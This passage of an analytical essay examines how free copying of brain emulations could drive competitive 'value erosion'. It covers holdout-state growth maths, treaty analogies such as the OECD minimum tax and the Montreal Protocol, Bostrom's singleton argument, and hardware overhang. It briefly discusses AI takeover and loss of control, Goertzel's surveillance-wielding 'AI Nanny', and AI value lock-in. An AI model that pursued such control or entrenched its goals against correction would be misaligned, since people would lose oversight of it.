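Suppose the holdout's economy doubles every H days and the restricted economies double every R days. The holdout's size relative to the others then doubles every

(H × R) ÷ (R − H) days

If H is 30 and R is 36, the relative doubling time is 180 days. A tenfold relative gain takes 3.32 doublings, or about 600 days. A hundredfold gain takes 6.64 doublings, or about 3.3 years, so a holdout with 1 per cent as much output as the rest of the world could match it in that time.

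| Restricted economies double every | Growth rate lost | Holdout gains tenfold in | Holdout gains a hundredfold in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.3 days | 1% | 28 years | 55 years |
| 33 days | 9% | 3 years | 6 years |
| 36 days | 17% | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 45 days | 33% | 10 months | 1.6 years |

There is plenty of time to negotiate if the restriction lowers the growth rate by only 1 per cent, or if growth is slow to begin with. If a free economy doubled every 15 years and a restricted one every 18, the free economy would take about 300 years to grow tenfold relative to the restricted one. This may help explain why costly rules survive today. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer.

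A restriction that makes an economy smaller does much less harm than one that slows its growth. If a copying limit caused a one-time 25 per cent cut in output, an economy doubling every 30 days would stay about 12 days behind where it would otherwise have been. But if the limit took a sixth of what the country would have reinvested in hardware, its doubling time would rise from 30 days to 36. A state worried about holdouts should therefore prefer restrictions that reduce consumption rather than reinvestment. It should also avoid a cap fixed at 250,000 copies, which would stop its workforce from growing.

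### What could slow the holdout

The calculation assumes that both sides can keep doubling. In 3.3 years the holdout would double 40 times and grow about a trillionfold, which no territory on Earth could support with anything like present technology.

Suppose instead that land and energy limit each economy to ten-thousandfold growth, which is roughly the ratio of the sunlight reaching Earth to human energy use. A holdout that starts with 1 per cent of the others' output reaches its limit after about 400 days, when its output is nearly 5 per cent of theirs. The others reach their own limit 80 days later, and the holdout's output is again 1 per cent of theirs.

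A great power is a more dangerous holdout. If it starts at 30 per cent, it overtakes everyone else combined after about 310 days and stays ahead for roughly 100 days. At a thousand times human speed, that is 274 subjective years, long enough to plan a war or claim resources in space. The holdout could make its lead permanent by using it to take territory.

Restricting trade could slow the holdout from the start. If an embargo raised its doubling time from 30 days to 36, its advantage would disappear. If the embargo stopped its growth completely, the holdout would afterwards need five days to catch up for each day of the embargo, or five years for a one-year embargo. An embargo this effective is plausible while only a few firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. It would stop working once the holdout could make its own, and it would also slow the other countries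 if they depended on the holdout's exports.

### Three conditions that could stop the race

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that results from competition and that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

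He describes three conditions that could in principle prevent such a future. A world government could ban a competitively useful practice everywhere. Independent states could do the same through strong multilateral coordination. If defense had a strong advantage over attack, a state could ignore its competitors, because even much larger ones could not conquer it.

Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered places. Each fisher drew a place by lot and moved to the next one every day. The fishers enforced the rules themselves by watching one another, which worked because a boat in the wrong place is easy to see. Minds that can be copied would be harder to monitor this way because copies can be hidden.

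Assadi's example of defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by sea. Modern weapons can also protect a weaker state. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would. A country that restricted copying might stay independent in the same way after a holdout had outgrown it. It would be less safe if Shulman is right that superorganisms could easily withstand retaliation. It also could not stop the holdout from taking resources that nobody yet owns.

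Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the three probabilities on the right are 70, 60 and 80 per cent. The bound is then their product, 34 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first, the bound falls to 30 per cent. To get the bound below 1 per cent, someone would have to be about 80 per cent confident in each condition, given that the earlier ones had failed. The true probability could be higher than the bound, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition.

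The bound holds only if an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions. A critic could object that modern states compete constantly yet keep many customs that give them no advantage. Assadi explains that technology now changes too quickly for selection to settle on the most advantageous practices. If progress eventually slowed, selection would have time to catch up. With emulations this might happen sooner, because they could go through a thousand subjective years of competition in one calendar year.

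### Why states fail to agree

States may fail to reach an agreement even when it would benefit everyone. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's account of war as a failure of bargaining. If two states agreed on each side's chance of winning, they could divide the disputed territory accordingly and avoid the destruction of a war.

One obstacle is private information. The United States would find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing information that would help an enemy destroy them. A state bargaining over copying would have similar reasons to hide how many trained minds it had stored, since that number would affect how fast it could expand if it left the agreement. Assadi suggests that cryptographic proofs or reliable lie detectors might let states reveal only what the bargain requires, but he allows that technology might favour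 deception instead.

The other obstacle is commitment. Suppose both sides agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and it receives 60 per cent of the territory. Nothing stops it from using its new strength to demand more. An agreement to limit copying would be especially vulnerable to this, because a member that cheated for a few months could become too strong to punish.

Escrow deposits, which Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed for environmental treaties, could help. In a fast-growing economy, a deposit would have to be invested to keep its value relative to output. If the economy doubled every 36 days, a fixed deposit equal to 10 per cent of output would shrink to less than 0.01 per cent after a year. States would also need a custodian that no member could pressure. Assadi notes that decentralised cryptographic escrow already exists, though it is used mostly for ransomware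 and other crime.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid these problems by showing one another their code, but Assadi is not convinced. He also considers whether growing wealth could make conflict less attractive, since richer people value each additional dollar less. That would help little under free copying, which keeps most people at subsistence.

### The global minimum tax

Governments have been trying to end a similar race in corporate taxation. In 2021 more than 135 countries and territories joined a plan organised by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Multinationals with revenue above €750 million would pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each place they operate. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) explains that members do not have to adopt the tax but must accept other members applying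 it.

Suppose a company makes $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside an exemption for some profits linked to staff and equipment, the tax falls $10 million short of the 15 per cent minimum. GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) explains who may collect the difference. The low-tax country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's home country can. If that country doesn't either, a backstop rule lets other countries where the group operates collect it.

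The company therefore pays $15 million whether or not the low-tax country joins. If that country stays out, it gives up $10 million and gains no advantage in attracting business. A government therefore has a financial reason to join even if it doesn't care about the agreement's aims. According to GGI, more than 60 countries had implemented the tax by August 2026.

This worked less well on a holdout as powerful as the United States. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, President Trump withdrew from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened retaliation against countries that applied the top-up. In January 2026 the 147 members of the OECD's tax forum agreed to a compromise. A multinational can avoid both the home-country top-up and the backstop if its headquarters are in a country whose own minimum taxes meet certain standards, but it still has to pay domestic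 top-up taxes. The United States is the only country to qualify so far, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*, though others can apply in 2027 or 2028.

The exemption restores part of the reward for staying out. If a low-tax country charges an American group 5 per cent, other countries can no longer use the global rules to collect the missing $10 million. The United States has its own minimum tax of about 14 per cent on foreign profits, but the campaign group FACT Coalition objects that it applies to a company's foreign profits as a whole. A company with $100 million taxed at 5 per cent and another $100 million taxed at 23 per cent pays 14 per cent on average. Ignoring the details of tax credits, it would owe nothing more under the American tax, whereas the global rules would have required another $10 million.

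A low-tax country can still collect the top-up itself, but to keep its tax within the global system it has to treat all groups alike. It could have tried to avoid this by charging the tax only to groups that another country would otherwise top up, and letting American ones pay 5 per cent. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026) reports that, under guidance from September 2026, such taxes will generally not count towards the minimum. The country must now choose between collecting from everyone and giving up revenue from other groups to attract American ones.

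Companies may also respond by moving. The American tax lawyers Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, write that the deal "allows and perhaps encourages" companies to locate in the United States. The OECD has promised to review by 2029 whether companies have moved their headquarters and whether profits are accumulating in places without a domestic top-up tax. Pinner (2026), in *US Group Can Fight Belgian Min. Tax Backstop, Court Says*, reports that Belgium's Constitutional Court let an American business group keep challenging the country's minimum-tax backstop because the Belgian subsidiaries of US companies may still be affected.

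Zorka Milin of the FACT Coalition told the International Bar Association that the compromise "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. That seems fair, since the top-up rule can make small tax havens better off if they join, but a country that could threaten the others negotiated an exemption for its own companies.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did better. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and aerosols and destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. They also restricted imports of some products that contained CFCs. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers unless it could show that it was obeying the limits anyway.

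The treaty also made joining cheaper for poor countries. They received an extra ten years to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund financed by richer members helped pay for the change. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. The trade restrictions were only part of the reason, because industry also developed affordable substitutes and damage to the ozone layer threatened holdouts too. A country that allowed free copying, by contrast, might believe that it would only gain.

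Cheating still occurred with CFC-11, a banned chemical whose emissions began rising again around 2012. Scientists reported the increase in 2018, and later research traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell. The delay was tolerable because the ozone layer changes slowly, but a country that spent the same six years doubling every 30 days while the others took 36 days would grow about 4,600-fold relative to them.

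### What an agreement on copying would need

CFCs mix into the atmosphere, so monitoring stations can detect them far from the factory. Nothing similar would reveal a single hidden copy, but an international agreement might not need to find one. A country can outgrow the others only by building much more hardware and the power plants to run it, which satellites and trade records could help expose. An agreement could therefore limit each country's total runtime and leave individual copies to national police.

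The penalty would have to match how much a country could gain by cheating before anyone acted. If cheating lets its economy double every 30 days instead of every 36, a country that cheats for a week ends up 2.7 per cent larger than it would have been. After 30 days it is 12 per cent larger, and after 180 days it is twice as large. Losing a deposit worth 3 per cent of its economy would cancel the gain from a week of cheating, but only about a quarter of the gain from a month. If the chance of detection were one in two, the deposit would have to be twice as large.

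Governments could not meet such deadlines if they had to negotiate each response. The minimum tax took about five years to spread to 60 countries, and a full review of its exemption may not happen until 2029. States would have to agree in advance on what evidence triggers a penalty, and perhaps let a treaty bot impose it.

Members could make joining profitable for the holdout by adapting the top-up rule. Suppose a subjective year of a copy's labour costs $10 in the holdout and $20 in member countries, which each add a $10 tax. Members could charge the same $10 on imports for every subjective year of work that went into them. If the holdout's exports to members took a million subjective years of work, members would collect $10 million. The holdout could keep that money by joining and charging the tax itself. Customs officers cannot see how much work a product took, so they could assume a high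 figure unless the exporter proved otherwise.

Unlike a tax haven, a holdout could prosper without business from the other countries. It could sell mainly to its own emulations and reinvest the proceeds, leaving members little to tax. To restrain it, members would then have to withhold something it needed to grow, such as chip-making machines, before it could make its own.

Generous terms would not be enough without that threat. If members offered to double the holdout's share of the world economy for joining, the holdout could gain just as much by staying out for 180 days. A powerful holdout might also demand an exemption, as the United States did. The exemption for American companies costs other countries some tax revenue each year, but an exemption from a copying limit would let one country keep growing faster than the others until they could no longer enforce the limit on anyone.

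## A single world authority that changes what competition rewards

A treaty on copying is weakest against a member strong enough to ignore it. Bostrom's 2004 paper argues that if competition would otherwise eliminate eudaemonic agents, only a singleton, not a collection of rival powers, could protect them for long. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which may or may not be a government.

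### The argument in steps

Bostrom's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Assume that competition, left alone, favours minds that give up consciousness or leisure over eudaemonic agents.
2. If some people choose a eudaemonic life and others do whatever multiplies fastest, the others will eventually dominate, however few they are at first.
3. There are only two ways to prevent this: stop the fast multipliers from arising, or change the conditions of success so that eudaemonic traits pay.
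4. Nobody could stop every such mind from arising.
5. Someone therefore has to change the conditions of success.
6. A state that does this alone becomes less productive, and rivals that do not will outgrow it.
7. Only a power without outside rivals can keep such a policy going.

Bostrom sees no strong reason either to believe the opening assumption or to reject it.

Bostrom considers prevention because random copying errors would be easy to stop. An employer could check each copy against the original before running it. But minds also change through learning, editing and new combinations of modules, and nobody can predict all the results. A society that wanted to rule out these changes would have to forbid personal experiment and social change, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure, and he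 sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He would therefore use prevention only against specific types of mind that are clearly dangerous.

That leaves the conditions of success, or what biologists call the fitness function, which relates a creature's traits to how fast its kind multiplies. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to fresh dishes. As Sotala recounts in *Technology will destroy human nature*, the strands shrank from 4,500 chemical units to 220 within 74 generations, because only fast copying helped them succeed. If Spiegelman had thrown away the shortest strands each time, longer ones would have survived.

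Bostrom rejects the complaint that his proposal would help the weak and unfit, because a society's laws and customs already affect which people and organisations multiply, and so partly determine who is fit. He also doesn't want to reshape the whole economy, because some minds that enjoy nothing may be harmless or useful, and unconscious robots might make everyone richer. He aims to maximise the resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep those resources above zero. If robots made the economy a hundred times larger and eudaemonic agents kept a tenth of it, they would have ten times as much as before.

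### Taxes, subsidies and bans

Bostrom prefers taxing minds that outsource their mental functions and subsidising eudaemonic minds to banning outsourcing, which would be the crudest policy. Some tasks gain much more from outsourcing than others, and a tax lets the most valuable outsourcing continue.

Suppose a mind saves $3 a year by outsourcing arithmetic, $1.50 by outsourcing language and 50 cents by outsourcing decisions about its own life. A ban on outsourcing would eliminate all $5 of savings. A tax of $2 on each outsourced function would leave only arithmetic worth outsourcing, so it would eliminate $2 of savings. Minds that outsource arithmetic would still be $1 better off than minds that keep all three functions, but a $1 subsidy to minds that keep all three, paid from the tax, would remove that advantage.

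The same method could protect leisure. Suppose some minds always work while others spend a third of their runtime on music. Free copying lowers the wage to $10 for a year of work, so the musical minds earn only $6.67, too little to pay for their hardware. Now suppose the authority collects a $2 annual tax from each mind that always works and gives $2 a year to each musical mind.

| | All-work mind | Musical mind |
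|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings at a $12 wage | $12 | $8 |
| Tax or subsidy | −$2 | +$2 |
| Running cost | $10 | $10 |
| Left over | $0 | $0 |

Neither kind can now afford to multiply faster than the other. If there are equal numbers of each, the tax pays for the subsidy. With the demand for labour in the earlier examples, employers hire about 694,000 years of work from 417,000 minds of each kind. Banning all-work minds would have the same effect as requiring a third of runtime to be leisure. Employers would hire only 444,000 years of work, but the minds would spend 222,000 years on music instead of 139,000.

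The authority could count both populations regularly and raise the tax whenever the musical minds' share of the total fell, so it would not have to calculate the right rates in advance. It would have to react quickly, because small differences in growth rates compound as fast between kinds of mind as between states.

Deciding who deserves the subsidy would be harder. Bostrom wants to protect minds that are conscious and value music for its own sake, but an inspector can observe only that a mind is playing music. Once music earned $2 a year, some minds would play it for the money, and an unconscious program might play it too. A tax on outsourcing avoids some of this difficulty because a purchase from an arithmetic firm leaves a record.

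Bostrom also mentions limits on what non-eudaemonic agents may own, and a ban on the most dangerous types, such as minds with psychopathic tendencies or values hostile to humans. An ownership limit would stop all-work minds from using their profits to buy ever more hardware. They might rent hardware instead, so the limit would have to cover what they used as well as what they owned.

### Why the market might not be enough

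People who care about eudaemonic lives could pay for them without a subsidy, and governments do not usually tax investment to make people enjoy themselves more. Bostrom gives three reasons why private choices might still fail to support such lives.

If property is insecure, powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob eudaemonic ones in a coup or through many small thefts, or persuade governments to pass laws in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they took because they would be less productive.

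Values can also drift. Suppose 1 per cent of eudaemonic minds turn into all-work minds each subjective year, and none turn back. After 100 years 37 per cent of the original group remain, and after 500 years less than 1 per cent. At a thousand times human speed, 500 subjective years take six calendar months. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which a mind authorises agents it trusts to reverse changes it would not have approved beforehand. These would help against deliberate editing but do less about values that shift slowly through ordinary experience.

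The remaining problem is that everyone benefits from the survival of eudaemonic agents, including those who pay nothing towards it. Suppose a million people would each give $5 to guarantee it, and a sufficient fund costs $1 million. The guarantee would be worth $5 million to them in total, but each dollar a person gives brings the fund only a millionth of the way to its target, which is worth 0.0005 cents to her. Nobody will contribute if everyone reasons this way.

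The blog Nintil, replying to a similar argument, suggests that people could escape many such traps if they were 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. That may be enough when generosity costs little and generous people face no competition, but generosity is expensive when the economy grows fast. In an economy that doubles monthly, someone who gives away 5 per cent of their returns and reinvests the rest will own about a third less after one year than someone who reinvests everything.

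### Forms of singleton

Bostrom says a single world authority, which he calls a singleton, could be a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, or a moral code so widely shared that it enforces itself. He thinks a singleton could interfere little in daily life and permit experiments, since it could step in later if one turned out badly. It could also wait to settle distant parts of space until it knew how to make settlers and their descendants want to obey its basic laws.

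He thinks better surveillance or lie detection could make a singleton easier to establish, and that a series of catastrophes might persuade states to unite. He also points out that political units have grown larger over history. Assadi observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time Earth will support life, and competition could resume when it broke up. Today's global institutions are far from being governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country that seeks weapons, but it cannot use force.

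In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposes a guardian program. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a huge number of robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work, and help to end disease and scarcity. Its goals would strongly discourage it from changing them, from quickly making itself smarter, and from doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

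Goertzel was concerned about dangerous technology rather than wages. He argued that nobody can halt technical progress, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that humans cannot watch everyone. He also thought a guardian would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that people could trust. Because he thought a permanent restraint on technology would be wrong, he proposed the guardian as a way to gain time. His later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a guardian that would permanently block vastly superhuman AI.

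His safeguards would need changes in a world of emulations. A 200-year guardianship would last 200,000 subjective years for minds running at a thousand times human speed. If copies counted as humans, someone could also rig the majority test by making more copies, just as they could rig an election.

*First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes giving the job to an emulation, because it would differ less from humans than other AI would. Goertzel's arguments count against this. He expected it to be harder to give reliable goals to a machine modelled closely on the brain, because its designers might not understand how it worked. When critics warned that power would corrupt the guardian, he replied that corruption by power is a fact about human psychology, not about intelligent systems in general. That reply would not apply to an emulated human, which would have human psychology.

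Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) uses an ancient god's name for competition in which everyone sacrifices something valuable to keep up. He concludes that human values will survive only if someone installs a "Gardener" over the whole universe to protect them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith identifies the Gardener with Bostrom's singleton and notes that Alexander saw its danger. Alexander wrote that central control risks producing a Stalin, while complete freedom leaves everyone in traps they could escape only together.

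Carlsmith is wary of the wish for this much control. People who fear that an AI will seize the universe for its own purposes may want the same power for themselves, and think it safe because their own values are good. He notes that traditions such as individual rights and checks and balances grew partly out of bad experience with such ambitions. He also thinks the case for a Gardener depends on how poorly good values do in competition, and on how much highly intelligent minds would coordinate without one.

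A ruler with no foreign rivals may still face challengers at home. Human dictators depend on generals and officials, and often have to secure their loyalty with policies that harm everyone else. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would need to manage its internal affairs so that no challenger could overturn its constitution. A force of loyal copies might achieve this, but it would also end a bad ruler's dependence on generals and officials, which is one of the main limits on what such a ruler can do.

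### Could anything else work?

Bostrom defines a singleton broadly, which makes his conclusion easier to defend. A stable alliance or a universal moral code can be a singleton, so a treaty on copying that every state permanently obeyed might count as one too. His claim that only a singleton would work therefore comes close to saying that some effective rule has to cover the whole world. Assadi, by contrast, treats world government and strong coordination between states as separate remedies.

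Secure defence is a real alternative to a world authority. A state that no attacker can conquer can subsidise music at home and let its rivals outgrow it. Assadi describes a strategy in which groups compete as hard as anyone until they are safe, and then live by their own values. The expansion of the universe might eventually provide such safety, since in tens of billions of years it will put groups of galaxies beyond one another's reach. The strategy requires people to give up enjoyment now for benefits in the remote future, and to keep their values meanwhile.

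A secure state would still have to stop all-work minds from taking over inside its borders, so it would need the same taxes and subsidies as a singleton, but only within its own territory. Secure defence could achieve Bostrom's minimum aim of keeping some resources under the control of eudaemonic agents. It could not achieve his larger aim of giving those agents as much as possible, because rivals could still claim unowned resources.

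In a passage he calls a detour, Bostrom also suggests that a war over resources would probably be fought between shifting alliances that mix eudaemonic agents with others, rather than between the two groups. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it by letting others scan their motives. Some eudaemonic agents could then support the side that eventually won in return for protection that the victors could never withdraw.

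Eudaemonic agents would have to make this deal while they still had enough resources to bargain with. If they held 10 per cent of the world's resources and two warring alliances held 45 per cent each, their support could decide the war. With only a tenth of a per cent, they would have little to offer.

Bostrom replies that the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and that people could create one directly without the waste and danger of a war. This preserves his conclusion but makes it matter less in practice, because eudaemonic agents might survive even if nobody had planned a world authority. The alliance would also depend on unbreakable commitments, and if minds can make those, rival states might be able to use them to keep a treaty.

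### Permanent tyranny

Bostrom warns that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. In a passage posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan calls succession the key to a totalitarian state's survival. As long as free countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to outside ideas or fall behind its rivals, and leaders exposed to those ideas may lose faith in the system. Caplan therefore sees great danger in any technology that solves the succession problem and any political movement towards world government.

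A ruler who was an emulation would not age, and could restart from a saved state whenever his views began to change. If he governed the whole world, he would also have no rivals to keep up with. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could let its economy and science stagnate, and that this might make it more stable, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one against only the changes that threaten the regime.

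Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years, and last for a thousand years or more, at 5 per cent, and repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008). In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours puts it below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are guesses. 80,000 Hours also lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways that totalitarian states have ended. A singleton with an emulated ruler would have no foreign enemies and need no successor, so of the three, only resistance could still end it.

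An essay from the Cato Institute objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving away. Without a world government, emulations could move more easily than any human, by sending a file abroad. The essay also argues that voters would understand even less about a world government than they do about a national one.

James Hughes, Hanson's opponent in the debate over copy limits, has favoured world government since he wrote a college application essay about it in 1978. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, agrees that government carries risks but replies that anarchy does too. The question is then which risk is larger. Write p for the chance that competition eliminates eudaemonic agents if there is no world authority, q for the chance that an authority becomes a permanent tyranny, and f for the chance that an authority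 which stays decent still fails to protect them. If tyranny and elimination are equally bad, an authority is the better bet when

p > q + (1 − q) × f

Caplan's 5 per cent is the chance that such a tyranny arises at all, so it cannot stand in for q, which is the chance that a given world government becomes one. If there is a one in four chance of a world government in the period he considers, his figure implies that q is 20 per cent. If f is 30 per cent, the right-hand side comes to 44 per cent, so the authority is worth creating only if p is higher than that. Someone who thinks tyranny is the worse outcome would require an even higher p.

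### Mistakes and decay

A well-meaning authority could also preserve a mistake forever. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi, citing a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how advanced AI could stop this change. It could store detailed values with error correction, run without ageing, and return to an earlier state if its goals drifted. A civilisation that let such systems make its most important decisions might keep the same values indefinitely. This "lock-in" would protect a bad subsidy rule just as effectively as a good constitution. If the founders wrongly decided that some unconscious program was conscious, they might fill the world with copies of it.

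Goertzel's guardian would have to listen when thoughtful people suggested that it had misread its goals, but it might misread that instruction too, and he admits that he has no perfect answer. A constitution could instead require regular reviews, though each would give someone an opportunity to seize control. If reviews took place every ten years and each carried a 1 per cent risk of someone seizing control, the risk of this happening at least once in a thousand years would be 63 per cent.

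Hanson raises a different objection, that nothing would replace a world government as it decayed. Assadi reports Hanson's observation that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all tend to "rot" with age, and competition normally replaces the ones that have decayed. An authority can partly answer this objection by keeping competition where it is useful. Assadi notes that firms could still compete for customers and politicians for votes in a world whose people had chosen its general direction. But the authority's own courts and tax offices would have no outside competitors, and in this scheme they would decide which kinds of mind could multiply.

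Assadi also doubts that anyone can do much about value erosion. He judges an effort by how much it lowers the probability of the bad outcome, and he expects that reduction to be small. If competition shapes history more than deliberate choices do, a deliberate choice to stop competition is likely to fail. Sotala accepts Bostrom's account of the danger but expects every attempt to create a singleton to fail.

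An attempt to create a world authority could fail to stop value erosion and still do harm, since steps towards world government raise the risk of global tyranny. Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of disaster could become the excuse for uniting the world under one government. Assadi suggests that better coordination between independent states may be a more promising goal. Bostrom does not conclude that people should start building a singleton. Even if only a singleton could prevent the loss of eudaemonic agents, he writes, which policies make sense now is a separate question.

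## Delaying or staging the arrival of emulations

Most of these remedies would be easier to adopt before anyone runs an emulation. An early cap would prevent surplus copies from being made, so the state would not have to choose which minds to stop, as it would under a late cap. Agreements also take time to spread. The global minimum tax took about five years, during which an economy that doubled every month would double 60 times. Delay would let governments write the rules, test ways of checking compliance and reach agreement before emulations and the employers who depend on them can lobby over the result.

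Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, notes that several authors had already called for regulation to slow progress towards machine intelligence and allow more time to make it safe. Hanson (2023), in *What if Cheap Emulations?*, expects the transition to an emulation economy to last less than a decade, and thinks people need to prepare for job losses. But delaying emulations could make the transition more sudden, depending on which necessary technology arrives last.

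### Why the order of the technologies matters

According to Hanson, emulation requires scanners, models of brain cells and fast computers. If fast enough computers arrive last, the first emulations will occupy some of the world's largest machines, and their number will grow only as computing gets cheaper. If scanners or cell models arrive last, computing may already be cheap enough to run millions of copies as soon as the first emulation succeeds.

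Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 possible histories by drawing the difficulty of each step at random. Computing was the last required technology to become ready in 56 per cent of them, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. With different data on past computing power, neuroscience was last in 51 per cent. Sandberg calls the percentages highly model-dependent, and many of the inputs are his own guesses.

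If computing is the last required technology to arrive in the model, $1 million pays for at most one emulation at the start, and perhaps only a thousandth of one. Emulations of small animals would also give plenty of warning. If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, $1 million may immediately pay for hundreds of emulations, or even billions in more extreme cases, though Sandberg is unsure how plausible those are. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come after a long period without apparent progress. After a breakthrough in scanning, a very large population could be copied from a few people's brains.

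The size of the jump depends on how long computing has been ready. Suppose one emulation becomes affordable in a certain year, but engineers need another d years to finish the cell models. If the computing a dollar buys triples every two years, as peak chip speed has roughly done, the same budget will then run

3^(d/2) emulations

Memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6 times every two years, so the jump would be much smaller if that set the cost.

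| Years of waiting | Emulations on the same budget, if speed sets the cost | If memory bandwidth sets the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 3 |
| 10 | 243 | 10 |
| 20 | 59,000 | 110 |
| 30 | 14 million | 1,150 |

Sandberg and Shulman called this surplus a "hardware overhang" in a 2010 talk about AI. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), argues that if clever software is the hard part, human-level AI will arrive late, when there is plenty of hardware to run it on, and so will change the world abruptly. He adds that the same applies to emulations if neuroscience is the hard part.

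If chips keep improving during a ban on emulation, every extra year increases the number of copies that people can run when the ban ends. A delay caused by a missing technology would have the same effect. This is a serious objection to delay. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) therefore concludes that emulation is broadly safer if it happens sooner, while processors are slower and its impact would be more gradual. Less confidently, the paper suggests that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

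Eckersley and Sandberg also think that the risks of emulation depend heavily on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. A delay might therefore be worthwhile if governments used it to secure computers, even if it increased the overhang.

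### How far the research has got

Researchers have mapped complete nervous systems only in very small animals. Simulations have grown much faster than maps because programmers can guess the unknown connections.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed map | Large simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Whole nervous system | Whole worm with a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | 127,400 neurons, over 50 million connections |
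| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion connections |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, with about 16,000 neurons | 86 billion neurons, with estimated wiring |

The maps of mouse and human tissue come from the 2025 review by Zanichelli and colleagues. The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, and experts have fully checked only 104 of its cells. Mapping has advanced furthest in the fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) present a map of a male's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* gives the number of connections as more than 300 million.

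The fly simulation in the table uses a real wiring map, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes its neurons as highly simplified. The mouse simulation covers the cortex and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*.

Fudan University's 2024 human brain simulation is much less like a brain than its size suggests. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, explains that the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains. They gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed on 14,000 graphics processors. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulation with about 100 trillion connections, but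 it also relies on brain imaging for its wiring. Its connections never change because too little is known about how real ones do.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post whose author made many of its estimates with an AI model, identifies how connections between neurons change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty. Methods that can show individual connections destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot use them to watch the same connections change. Most of the rules behind these changes, once known, would probably apply to everyone, but each person would still need a separate scan.

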